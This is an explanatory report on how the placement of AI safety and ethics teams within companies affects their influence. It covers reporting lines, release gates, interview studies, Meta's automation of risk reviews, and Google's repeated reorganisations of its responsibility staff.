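# What Happens to AI Safety Work When It Is Classed as Ethics or Reputation Management

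## Where safety work sits in a company, and what each place implies

In September 2026 Google moved about 90 people who assess the risks of its AI models from Google DeepMind to its global affairs department, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). DeepMind is the laboratory that builds the models, and global affairs handles lobbying and public policy.

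AI companies employ staff to find, prevent or limit harm from their own systems. This safety work ranges from checking whether a hiring tool scores women lower than men to testing whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. Companies differ on which department it belongs to. Some treat it as research on the models, some as part of building products, some as a legal duty, and some as a way to protect the company's reputation with governments and the press. One company can hold several of these views at once. Respondents to the survey in *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) could describe responsible AI, a common industry name for this work, as any combination of a compliance and legal issue, a core part of AI strategy, a way to improve brand reputation, and a necessity for safety and security.

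The law mostly lets companies choose where safety work sits. EU privacy law requires certain organizations to appoint a data protection officer, but the EU's AI Act has no comparable requirement for a team or role, as *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. Executives therefore decide where to place safety staff, and they can change that decision later. The placement determines who sets the staff's goals and, in many cases, whose budget their salaries come from.

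### Ethics, catastrophic risk, trust and safety

An ethics team works on fairness, social impact or the company's published AI principles, often under the name "responsible AI" or "responsible innovation". Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, studied this work through 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviews with 14 people who held such jobs. They sorted the work into seven occupations. Technical researchers had the most postings (24), followed by researchers in law, philosophy and social science (14). The others were data scientist, engineer, manager, director and policy analyst. An ethics team may therefore contain few philosophers, and its members could plausibly fit into a research lab, an engineering group or a policy office.

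A catastrophic-risk team works on severe dangers, such as a model giving someone real help in making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon (which specialists call uplift), or people losing control of a model that acts on its own. Google DeepMind was looking for nuclear experts in October 2026 to help curb dangerous misuse of AI, according to *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026).

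Trust and safety is an older department, familiar from social networks and online marketplaces. Its staff work to stop users from abusing the company's services, for example through fraud or harassment.

The boundaries between these places are loose. A user who asks a chatbot for poison recipes concerns the trust and safety team, because he is abusing a service, and also the catastrophic-risk team, because the next model may produce more effective recipes. The team that Google moved in 2026 had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and had also studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Google had already split up its responsibility staff in 2024. Its *Building for our AI future* announced that the responsible AI teams in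 the research division would join DeepMind, closer to the people who build the models. Other responsibility teams had already moved to the central trust and safety department, where Google was putting more money into testing AI.

The names given to this work don't help much either. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals at eight technology companies in the United States in 2023. These people measured harms, audited systems and attacked their own companies' models to expose faults, under the headings responsible AI, AI ethics, and trust and safety. But many trust and safety staff do no AI ethics work.

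### What a reporting line does

The managers in a team's reporting line set its goals, usually by the quarter, and their own deadlines influence which goals they choose. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams worked toward goals two weeks to three months away, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. A safety team under a product manager will probably have to plan around the product manager's deadlines.

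The same managers judge the staff's work and recommend promotions. A tester who finds a serious fault three days before launch has done the job well, but a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may not give the tester credit for it at the annual review. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), on how product managers handle ethical decisions, notes that staff often face unclear mandates when performance metrics leave out ethics. They then have to guess how much time the company wants them to spend on ethics.

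Access to models also tends to follow the reporting line. A model in development exists only on the company's internal systems, and staff need permission to use it. Those in the group that builds it can try early versions while the developers can still change the training data. Staff elsewhere may first see the model after training is over, when the practical remedies are mostly filters and warnings. Even teams placed close to development can lack good information. The ethics teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study sat inside product or engineering organizations but still learned of product plans largely through personal contacts. One researcher described relying on "essentially folk knowledge" to work out what the team should audit.

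A warning normally goes up the line one manager at a time, and each manager may pass it on, soften it or keep it. Much depends on who is the first person in that line with the power to delay a launch, and on what that person would lose by doing so. In the interviews for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), several practitioners said that their concerns got a hearing because of their seniority, which a junior tester does not have. Another had seen ethical problems but said that managers and the responsible AI team had difficulty communicating. Interviewees said that internal review boards and a way to escalate issues to management helped. Both can let staff raise concerns without depending on the goodwill of an immediate boss.

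### Budgets, release gates and embedded staff

A budget category is the account that pays for a team. Overhead covers costs that don't belong to any one product, such as offices and human resources, and a safety team in that category competes with them when executives look for savings. If safety work counts as a product cost, it competes with new features for the same product manager's money. If it counts as research, it is more likely to compete with the next model and the chips to train it. The budget category may differ from the reporting line, since a research director can manage a team whose salaries come out of the policy department's account. Some safety work has hardly any budget. Five of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed did it on contract or as volunteers, and one of them had informally taken over, with volunteer labor, some of the work of a senior employee the company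 had laid off.

A release gate is an approval that a model or product must have before it can launch. A gate may start as an optional review. At some companies in the same study, staff at first had to chase product teams to take part in ethics reviews, which became compulsory once the leadership backed them. The mature process had several checkpoints, with specific people responsible for approving each stage. At one company, product teams went through it alongside their privacy, security and accessibility reviews. Teams had to make essential fixes before release but could leave slower ones for a later version. Even a compulsory review is not a gate if the product team can launch despite the reviewers' objections.

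A central team serves the whole company, while embedded staff work inside each product or research team. *aiSTROM* (2021), a guide to corporate AI strategy, calls the central group the hub and the business units the spokes, terms it takes from management literature on AI teams in general. A central team can apply one standard everywhere, and some can also block projects. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes central AI governance teams at technology and consulting firms that decide which AI projects the company should pursue. The weakness of a central team is its distance from the people who build products. During the research for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study of ethics staff, the researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at Big Tech firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances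 are too few to generalize from, but it is hard to see how a team could influence products whose managers don't know it exists. Embedded staff avoid that problem, but they depend on the people whose work they criticize.

Sociologists of organizations use "decoupling" to mean a gap between a company's formal policies or offices and what it does, or between what it does and the results it claims to seek. Examples are a company that publishes fairness principles but never applies them, and one whose staff complete every risk review on schedule while its products keep causing the same harm.

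### Five homes for safety work

Safety work usually sits in research, product engineering, legal and compliance, or global affairs or communications, or it reports directly to the chief executive or board. In each place, the manager is responsible for something besides safety, and we can guess a good deal about the safety work from that other responsibility. The guesses below assume that staff drift toward whatever earns their manager credit. They are hypotheses, and the evidence may well contradict some of them.

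| Home | What earns the manager credit | Expected influence | Expected survival | Expected priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Better models, discoveries, publications | Strong on how developers train and test a model; weak on how the company sells it | Good while the company pays for long-range work; poor when research has to show a commercial return | Technically interesting problems and the dangers of future models, ahead of current users' complaints |
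| Product engineering | Launches on schedule, usage, revenue | Many small fixes; little power to stop a launch | Tied to the product, and better if the work visibly improves quality | Faults that users notice and engineers can measure; less on slow or diffuse harm |
| Legal and compliance | Few lawsuits, fines and regulatory findings | Strong where a law applies, weak elsewhere, and often late in development | Steady as long as the law demands the work | Harms that a statute names, and records that would satisfy a regulator |
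| Global affairs or communications | Favorable laws, good relations with governments, good press | Strong on public commitments and looming embarrassments; weak on training | Rises and falls with political and press attention | Risks that officials and reporters ask about; reluctance to publish awkward findings |
| Chief executive or board | The fortunes of the company as a whole | Potentially the greatest, since one person can stop a launch, but dependent on that person's attention | Secure under a sympathetic leader, and liable to end abruptly under another | A few severe risks that could threaten the company, and whatever worries the leader |

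There is a little support for some of this. Professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) described compliance teams cut off from operations, which limited their oversight, and departments that wanted another department to take responsibility for AI compliance. Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues (2022), of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, advise anyone building an ethics team to win over the leadership. They argue that different units have different incentives, and that leaders can give them a common mandate, as well as resources and "air-cover" for experiments. This is practical advice more than evidence for a direct line to the top. One of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also thought that this dependence on those in power left such teams' work at risk of being "wiped out overnight".

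Safety work might have more influence in global affairs than expected, because the head of that department may speak to the chief executive every day. An objection might get further through that office than through a laboratory busy with its next model. Legal and compliance might also be a better place for safety work than expected, if engineers take a lawyer's "no" more seriously than a colleague's.

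It is also hard to tell how much a safety team's position in a company affects its influence. Executives who care about safety may both give the team a strong position and listen to it, in which case the position itself would add little. Comparing one company's research-based team with another's legal-based team cannot resolve this. A move within one company is more informative, because much of the staff and the business stay the same while the manager changes.

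### Name, reporting line and authority

A safety team's move within a company is easy to misread. People tend to conflate the team's name, its reporting line and its authority to block a launch, but any one of these can change without the others.

A hypothetical company sells a chatbot that answers medical questions. Its Responsible AI team reports to the head of research, and no new version can launch without the team's approval. In testing, the team finds that a new version recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller in one out of 200 conversations. The team withholds its approval, which delays the launch.

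Suppose the company had renamed the team AI Safety beforehand. The team would have the same boss, the launch would still need its signature, and the chatbot would still be delayed. If the team had instead kept its old name but moved under the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, it could still refuse to sign. But its work might change over a year or two, because the new boss has more reason to care about dosing errors, which bring lawsuits, than about users gradually ceasing to see their doctors, which probably wouldn't. Or suppose the name and the boss had stayed the same, but the company had rewritten one line of its launch procedure so that the team "advises" where it used to approve. The team would report the same error to the same head of research, but the chatbot would launch on Thursday because the team could no longer block it.

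Outsiders would tend to hear least about the changes that mattered most for that launch. The new name would appear on the company's website, and a newspaper might report the move to the legal department, but the edited procedure would probably stay inside the company. Executives can also make all three changes at once and cut the budget in the same week. If the team's influence then falls, the new reporting line may have had little to do with it.

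## How much say safety and ethics staff have over products

Ethics staff say they can usually find and measure a problem, but someone else, most often a product manager, decides whether to fix it before launch. Most of the evidence on this subject comes from interviews with ethics staff. Three studies, based on interviews from 2019 to 2023, describe the arrangement in detail, but companies have changed their procedures since then.

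### Three interview studies

Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Fifteen had an official role in responsible AI. The other 11 did the work outside their job function, and many such volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. More than half of the 26 worked alone. They most often described employers that acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Some used that pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models close to deployment.

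Ali and three colleagues held 25 interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), mostly with current or former ethics staff. They found three barriers. Launches came first, so product teams resisted anything that might delay one. Companies rewarded people for moving metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff could rarely express their results in those terms. Companies also reorganized so often (one intern's team had three bosses in three months) that ethics staff kept losing the contacts and knowledge they depended on.

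Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed their 26 professionals between February and July 2023, when some companies already had regular procedures for reviewing products before release. They asked separately whether ethics staff could make their methods part of company routine and whether those routines changed products. Staff had often established the routines but had much less success in changing products. The researchers called the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version of a product that a company can usefully release. Ethics work goes ahead if staff can justify it as legal compliance, product quality or crisis control, but otherwise it mostly does not.

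These samples are small and self-selected, and the researchers recruited many participants through acquaintances, LinkedIn and earlier interviewees. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. It is hard to tell which way this biases the findings, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst stories may have signed the strictest agreements. The studies include little from product managers, whom interviewees describe as the people to win over. They also deal mostly with unfairness, opaque models and toxic or false output, so their findings may not apply well to teams working on catastrophic risk.

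### From a concern to a launch decision

Ethics staff can't raise concerns about a product they don't know exists, and some product teams keep release dates secret even from colleagues. Academics had publicly criticized one part of a large technology company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team. He said the company was "well-managed", so ethical issues rarely came up.

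Product teams that do ask for advice often ask late, after they have trained the model. One person in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had adapted by concentrating on fixes that a team could still apply at that stage.

Ethics staff have the most control over the next step, testing the product, because measuring a fault doesn't delay anyone. Fixing it might, so they have to argue for the fix. They are at a disadvantage because a product manager can usually estimate what a feature will earn, while harm that hasn't happened yet is much harder to count. One doctoral student interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its AI products alone than by deliberately slowing them down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company carried on as before. When ethics staff did have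 figures, engineers would ask whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and often neither the law nor the research offered an answer.

If the product team accepts that there is a problem, it negotiates the remedy with safety and ethics staff. The product team may choose a quick patch that hides the fault without fixing its cause. Before public demonstrations of its upcoming products, one company introduced a company-wide list of blocked terms, which broke other systems.

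The product manager usually makes the launch decision, working to a date set by executives. Ethics staff can appeal to executives, some of whom take their side, while others see no benefit to themselves in doing so. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that was getting in the way of a launch.

One applied scientist in Ahlawat and colleagues' study ran into most of these obstacles. A product team did not give the ethics staff access to a version that matched what customers used, so they had to write scripts to scrape data from the product to audit it properly. On a generative AI product, the scientist's team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers for fear of misuse. The product team considered this feature a selling point and kept it, but agreed to stricter limits on other parts of the system as a compromise.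 The scientist summed up the instructions before one major launch as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The scientist still thought product managers should make the final decision, since the model also had to be useful and affordable.

Several other interviewees seemed as content as the scientist to supply information and let others decide. Many had little idea how product teams weighed their findings. Some who worked on generative AI said their companies had known about faults before they dominated the news but had not prioritized fixing them.

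### Persuasion and its risks

Staff who can't order a fix have to persuade someone else to make it. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs", adapted from a sociological term for people who try to change an institution from within. One man in trust and safety would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results. Another interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product. A third said of messaging them, "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much."

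Ethics staff worked closely with sympathetic teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. The scrutiny a product received therefore depended partly on its engineers' attitudes, and the indifferent teams may well have needed it more.

A legal argument is much stronger. One manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, that "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". A public crisis also helps for a while. Product teams gave way more easily during elections or periods of unrest, and one engineer's emergency measure grew into a broader project on sensitive content. But where there is no legal risk and fairness would make the product worse in some way, a manager who worked on fairness saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Staff who know this may stop asking, and this self-restraint can also affect what they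 choose to study.

Staff who have to rely on persuasion also take a personal risk. Companies promote people for meeting deadlines and improving metrics, so a reviewer who wants a delay is asking colleagues to put their own careers second, often without a rule to back up the request. The man in trust and safety had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer. He left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious fault just before or after a launch, and would then have to act as a whistleblower without protection. He said ethics staff in that position were often too junior to be making such decisions.

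Many interviewees thought that people from marginalized backgrounds faced greater risk. One Black woman said that the work "hits differently" for people who have experienced discrimination themselves. She often felt she had to speak up, and she had to stay diplomatic when the pushback was hostile. Several interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. In the 2019 interviews, a few people described stress, and Rakova and colleagues noticed that voices changed when the conversation turned to ethical tensions or accountability. Some interviewees had left their organizations by October 2020, though they may have left for other reasons.

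### What has changed since 2023

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The early studies describe many lone advocates who improvised. From 2023 on, researchers more often found dedicated jobs, compulsory checklists and internal audits, and teams that looked for bias at the start of a project. At some companies, good documentation now counts toward an employee's performance targets. Vaast's study is unusual among the 161 because she interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and in 2023. They thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

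Companies' priorities seem to have changed less than their procedures. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and papers from 2024 and 2025 still report this. Responsible AI staff remain short of time and engineers, and they often have to fit their tests into the product team's schedule. Startups give the work even less support than large companies. The count is a rough guide because about two-thirds of the studies relied on interviews, often with the people most likely to feel neglected.

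Direct observation is rarer. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers observed staff at one technology company in 2023, sitting in on three governance team meetings, eight project team meetings, and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They had set out to improve the company's templates, checklists and audits, but found that a better checklist would not have helped much. The bigger problem was that technical staff resisted the process or felt it had little to do with them. The study covers only one company, but the researchers saw the resistance themselves rather than relying on an ethics team's account.

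Hardly anyone has measured whether ethics teams change products. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, and interviews can't establish what a company would have launched without its ethics team. Companies could learn a lot from their own records. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies that build a bias test into their system for trying out product changes track how often a change fails the test and managers approve it anyway. This measure would miss harms that nobody tests for, but it would be a better guide to influence than the number of reviews.

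### What a release gate changes

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that control over an AI system requires the power to stop it while doing so can still make a difference, so a person who can only warn, audit or recommend a delay has no control.

The difference between advising and approving matters most when the two sides disagree. Suppose an ethics team wants a fix that would take two weeks, and the launch is on Monday. If the team can only advise, the product manager can launch on schedule and promise to look into the problem in the fall. If she needs their approval, she has to reach an agreement with them to launch on time. She may offer the team an engineer, launch without the faulty feature, or commit in writing to a fix in the next version. The team can withhold approval until they get a satisfactory answer, without having to prove that the fault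 will cost the company money.

A compulsory release review can also affect a product before anyone refuses approval. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams at companies with such a review expected it and had to think about possible harms in advance. They also had to hand over risk assessments and test results, which ethics staff elsewhere had to ask for as a favor. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked under such a system. Product teams filled in an impact assessment at the start of development, and if it showed a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve the product. Most interviewees did not describe a process this formal.

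A launch review is only as strong as the reviewer's freedom to refuse approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a product to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on its launch. They compare this to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop production without fear of punishment. It also matters who can overrule the reviewer. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop with 13 small groups at a machine-learning conference, and several groups asked for a veto that no other consideration could override. Few companies are likely to grant one, and they could fairly object that a reviewer with an absolute veto can also block a useful product for a bad reason.

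Developers of the most advanced models have written procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but many don't make clear who is responsible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will handle severe risks. Among the parts on decision-making, the companies did best on these procedures, but nine of the 12 scored 25% or less on naming the person responsible for a risk. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its framework did not specify whether this officer was responsible for all the risks or had an advisory role.

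Those scores rate what companies put in writing. A company could have an excellent procedure that nobody has ever used to stop anything, and Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact". They propose that companies publish the number of decisions challenged, decisions changed as a result, and launches or systems stopped. They consider the number of changed decisions the most informative, because a good challenge can make it unnecessary to stop a launch or system.

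### Meta's risk reviews

For years, product teams at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, could not send an update to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. The assessors asked whether a change might violate privacy, harm minors, or help spread misleading or toxic content. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, legally required the company to review its products for privacy.

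In the spring of 2025 Meta began to automate the process. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported from internal documents in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that AI would soon handle up to 90% of risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether to ask for a human review. According to EMARKETER, a market research firm, the technology news site The Information had reported in February that Meta's privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches.

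Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The internal documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts may be true, since a sensitive area can contain many trivial updates. But someone has to recognize which updates are trivial, and the AI system relies on the product team's answers to the questionnaire.

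Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He had seen some earlier self-assessments turn into box-checking that missed significant risks, but he thought automation could streamline the reviews up to a point. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, said that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, although people should still check it. The privacy campaign group EPIC argued in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI cannot accurately judge risks that depend on who will use a product and in what setting.

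The change takes away much of the bargaining power that reviewers had when their approval was required. A product manager who once needed a reviewer's approval can now, in most cases, launch without speaking to one. A reviewer who hears about the project and objects can once again only try to persuade the manager. Users in the European Union may be less affected, because Meta said in an internal announcement that its European headquarters in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and data there. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to police harmful content more strictly.

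In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told employees that the company needed fewer roles because of automation. He gave a fuller public defense in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), writing that experts had often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. He wrote that AI now does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems, and that the goal is to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default".

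Some of his case is strong. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, or at least 80 every working day, and human reviewers can't have given each one much thought. The new system also scans proposals and code while engineers are still writing them. Ethics staff at other companies had complained for years that product teams consulted them too late, and an automatic check might catch a fault while it is still easy to fix. Meta may therefore catch more ordinary faults while making it harder for anyone to stop a launch over an unusual one.

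Human oversight of a system this size can also become a formality. A committee of Meta's board oversees privacy and product compliance, but Meta's *Privacy Progress* commits it only to meeting at least quarterly, so it can hardly examine individual launches. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), on how AI companies delegate decisions to AI agents, warns that formal human authorization may not guarantee that a human makes the decision. An expert who confirms the AI's decisions on dozens of projects a day may be approving them with little judgment of their own. Protti gives no figures for how often Meta's experts overturn the AI's first pass, or how many launches they have delayed since the AI took over.

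## Safety teams that report to lobbying, legal or communications executives

Google's head of global affairs has spoken for the company's AI ethics reviews since they began. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and the company set up a team called Responsible Innovation to check its projects against new AI principles. Kent Walker, then senior vice-president of global affairs, described the process in a blog post. WinBuzzer reported that Google had completed 100 reviews by then, and that some had led it to change its research on visual speech recognition, or lip-reading by computer.

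Jen Gennai, who had led user research in trust and safety, founded the team. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, her staff included experts in ethics, human rights and racial justice, who worked with product and engineering teams. Google moved this team or its counterparts in research five times between 2021 and 2026.

### Google's researchers and reviewers, 2021 to 2023

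Google's fairness researchers worked in a different department, Google Research. In February 2021, less than three months after the disputed departure of Timnit Gebru, who had co-led the Ethical AI team, Google put that team and its other fairness groups into a new center under one vice-president, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as a move to stabilize the groups after months of chaos. Croak was an engineer who worked on keeping Google's services running, and she reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI. Google had already asked her to moderate a meeting between managers and angry researchers. In the video announcing her appointment, she said she wanted people in the field to argue more diplomatically. Although the center was part of the research department, Google clearly hoped it would also end a public quarrel.

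In 2022 Google expanded Gennai's team of reviewers and moved it to the legal side of the company, in the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which was part of global affairs. The stated aim was "more centralized governance across all Google product areas", according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). When Croak and Gennai (2023) introduced that update together in *Responsible AI*, Croak ran a research group and Gennai ran a compliance team.

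In 2022 the reviewers carried out hundreds of reviews at the request of teams including Search, YouTube, Ads and the Assistant. They could approve a launch, approve it with recommendations, or call for a more thorough rework. Most products that went through a fairness consultation were approved on condition that the team applied the suggestions. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching, such as keeping a diagnostic tool from doctors.

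A review could change a model considerably, as happened with Imagen and Parti, which turn text into pictures. The reviewers saw that pictures of people could be deepfakes, pornography or insulting stereotypes, and Google blocked both models from producing any pictures of people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed because rival models could produce them. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that an existing filter could catch the photorealistic ones, so Google allowed pictures of people that weren't photorealistic. It still decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards.

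A year later Google made the opposite decision. It weighed the risk of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators, and chose to offer photorealistic images of people with strict testing and filters, according to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). The reviewers had moved to compliance by then, but OpenAI had also released ChatGPT, and competition seems the more likely reason for the change.

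The team, which now reported to a compliance officer, rebuilt its risk assessment with techniques from the compliance office and aligned it with coming regulation in the United States and the European Union. By 2023 a company-wide process was checking early designs against existing law, emerging legislation and technical standards as well as the AI principles. The reviewers also kept examining stereotypes and misinformation, which few laws covered, so the new reporting line had not narrowed their work to legal compliance.

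In 2023 the number of reviews by Google's team of about 30 people more than doubled to over 500, or roughly two every working day. Google wrote that it reviewed all its generative AI projects, but Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* describes the team's guidance as optional for most product teams. Both could be true if Google had a stricter rule for generative AI than for other projects.

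One of the projects was Bard, Google's first public chatbot. Google had put LaMDA, the model behind Bard, through 11 separate reviews by the end of 2022. Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the New York Times in April 2023 that two of Gennai's reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation from their risk assessment and played down the dangers. She told the newspaper that Bard was an experiment and that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether it went ahead. She also said she had corrected wrong assumptions and added some risks to the assessment.

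Gennai, the reviewers' boss, worked in compliance rather than for the people building Bard, and she had no launch date of her own to meet. That independence is the main appeal of placing a team in compliance, but she still did not pass on the reviewers' recommendation.

### Closer to the models, and away again

Gennai left in January 2024, and Google moved 90% of her team to trust and safety. Employees wondered how the reviews would continue. Google said the work would go on and that the team was now at the center of its trust and safety efforts. The team still reported up to the same executive, because trust and safety was also part of global affairs. But its new colleagues mostly dealt with people who abused Google's services, while the reviewers had been judging what Google itself designed.

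Google drew wide criticism for an image tool that produced historically false pictures of people. Soon afterward, in April, it moved its responsible AI researchers to DeepMind to be, in its words, "closer to where the models are built and scaled". It also began to standardize the launch requirements for AI features. Trust and safety received new money for testing, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) interpreted as an attempt to make one team accountable for the risks of consumer products.

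The arrangement made some sense, because researchers who looked for faults in the models worked beside the people who trained them, and those who looked for faults in products worked in a department that served the whole company. But not all of DeepMind's safety teams work under a scientist. According to Stanford's *Tom Lue*, its vice-president of "frontier AI global affairs", a former general counsel, oversees frontier safety and governance teams along with the legal and public policy staff.

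DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run DeepMind, would become its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the management, including the Gemini models and the Gemini app, and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai told employees that the company had to "accelerate all this work". Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, several leading researchers had gone to competitors, and some employees had resigned over a new deal with the Pentagon.

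Three weeks later Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen an internal email, reported that DeepMind's AI responsibility team would move to global affairs. The team's 90 or so people test for weapons risks and study chatbots' effects on users. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) relays her account.

Team members told their managers that they would lose independence and see less of the Gemini developers' work. They feared they might then not know which research questions to ask. DIGITIMES also reports a concern that the team would be slower to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, some members asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Those requests are better evidence of alarm than complaints on a message board, because these people were willing to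 change jobs to avoid the new department, but they don't show whether the alarm was justified.

Google denied that the move would affect its safety programs. It said that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned Daily News summary, reports that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computers and that groups working on model behavior, privacy and security would stay at DeepMind. If that is right, Google moved a large part of its safety work, but not all of it.

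In 2024 Google thought that responsibility staff did better work near the model builders, but in 2026 it thought they did better near one another. Its statement gave no example of a problem that the move would solve, though two years of experience might have shown that scattered teams were duplicating tests. DeepMind's search for nuclear experts in October suggests that the laboratory still wanted some of this expertise close at hand.

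### Facebook's rules and its lobbyists

Facebook is an older example of this arrangement. Joel Kaplan, its head of public policy, was responsible for the company's relations with politicians and also oversaw the content policy staff, who write the rules on what users may post.

In August 2020 Newley Purnell and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal that Facebook employees who policed dangerous speech had concluded that T. Raja Singh, a politician from India's governing party, had broken the company's hate speech rules and should be banned. Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public policy executive in India, opposed applying the rules to him. Her job included lobbying the Indian government, and she told staff that punishing politicians from the party would damage Facebook's business in the country. Facebook acknowledged that Das had raised concerns about political fallout, but said this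 was not the only factor in its decision to leave Singh on the platform. It banned him a few weeks after the article appeared.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer until 2018, argued that the underlying problem was that one department was responsible for both the platform's rules and keeping governments happy. He wanted the company to separate the two. Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led the civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political misinformation, also called for a separation. Both had dealt with the policy department from inside the company, but they had also lost arguments there, which may have influenced their view of it.

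Facebook's integrity staff once proposed reducing the spread of posts favored by hyperactive users, who were often partisan and sometimes fake. According to a May 2020 Wall Street Journal article by Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman, Kaplan objected that the change could also hurt harmless enthusiasts, such as supporters of a Girl Scout troop. Mark Zuckerberg approved the proposal but cut its strength by 80%. Kaplan defended his vetting of such plans, telling the newspaper he had tried to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. His defense was reasonable, since someone needs to check whether a safety measure will punish the wrong people, but the problem was that he also had to handle angry calls from Washington.

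Meta, formerly Facebook, promoted Kaplan to run global affairs in January 2025. Within days he announced that the company would end its fact-checking program in the United States, saying the program had led to too much censorship. Donald Trump, who had long attacked Facebook's moderation, was about to take office. The timing is consistent with Stamos's argument, but Zuckerberg also announced the change, and he could have ordered it regardless of which department the fact-checkers dealt with.

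### How the placement could weaken safety work

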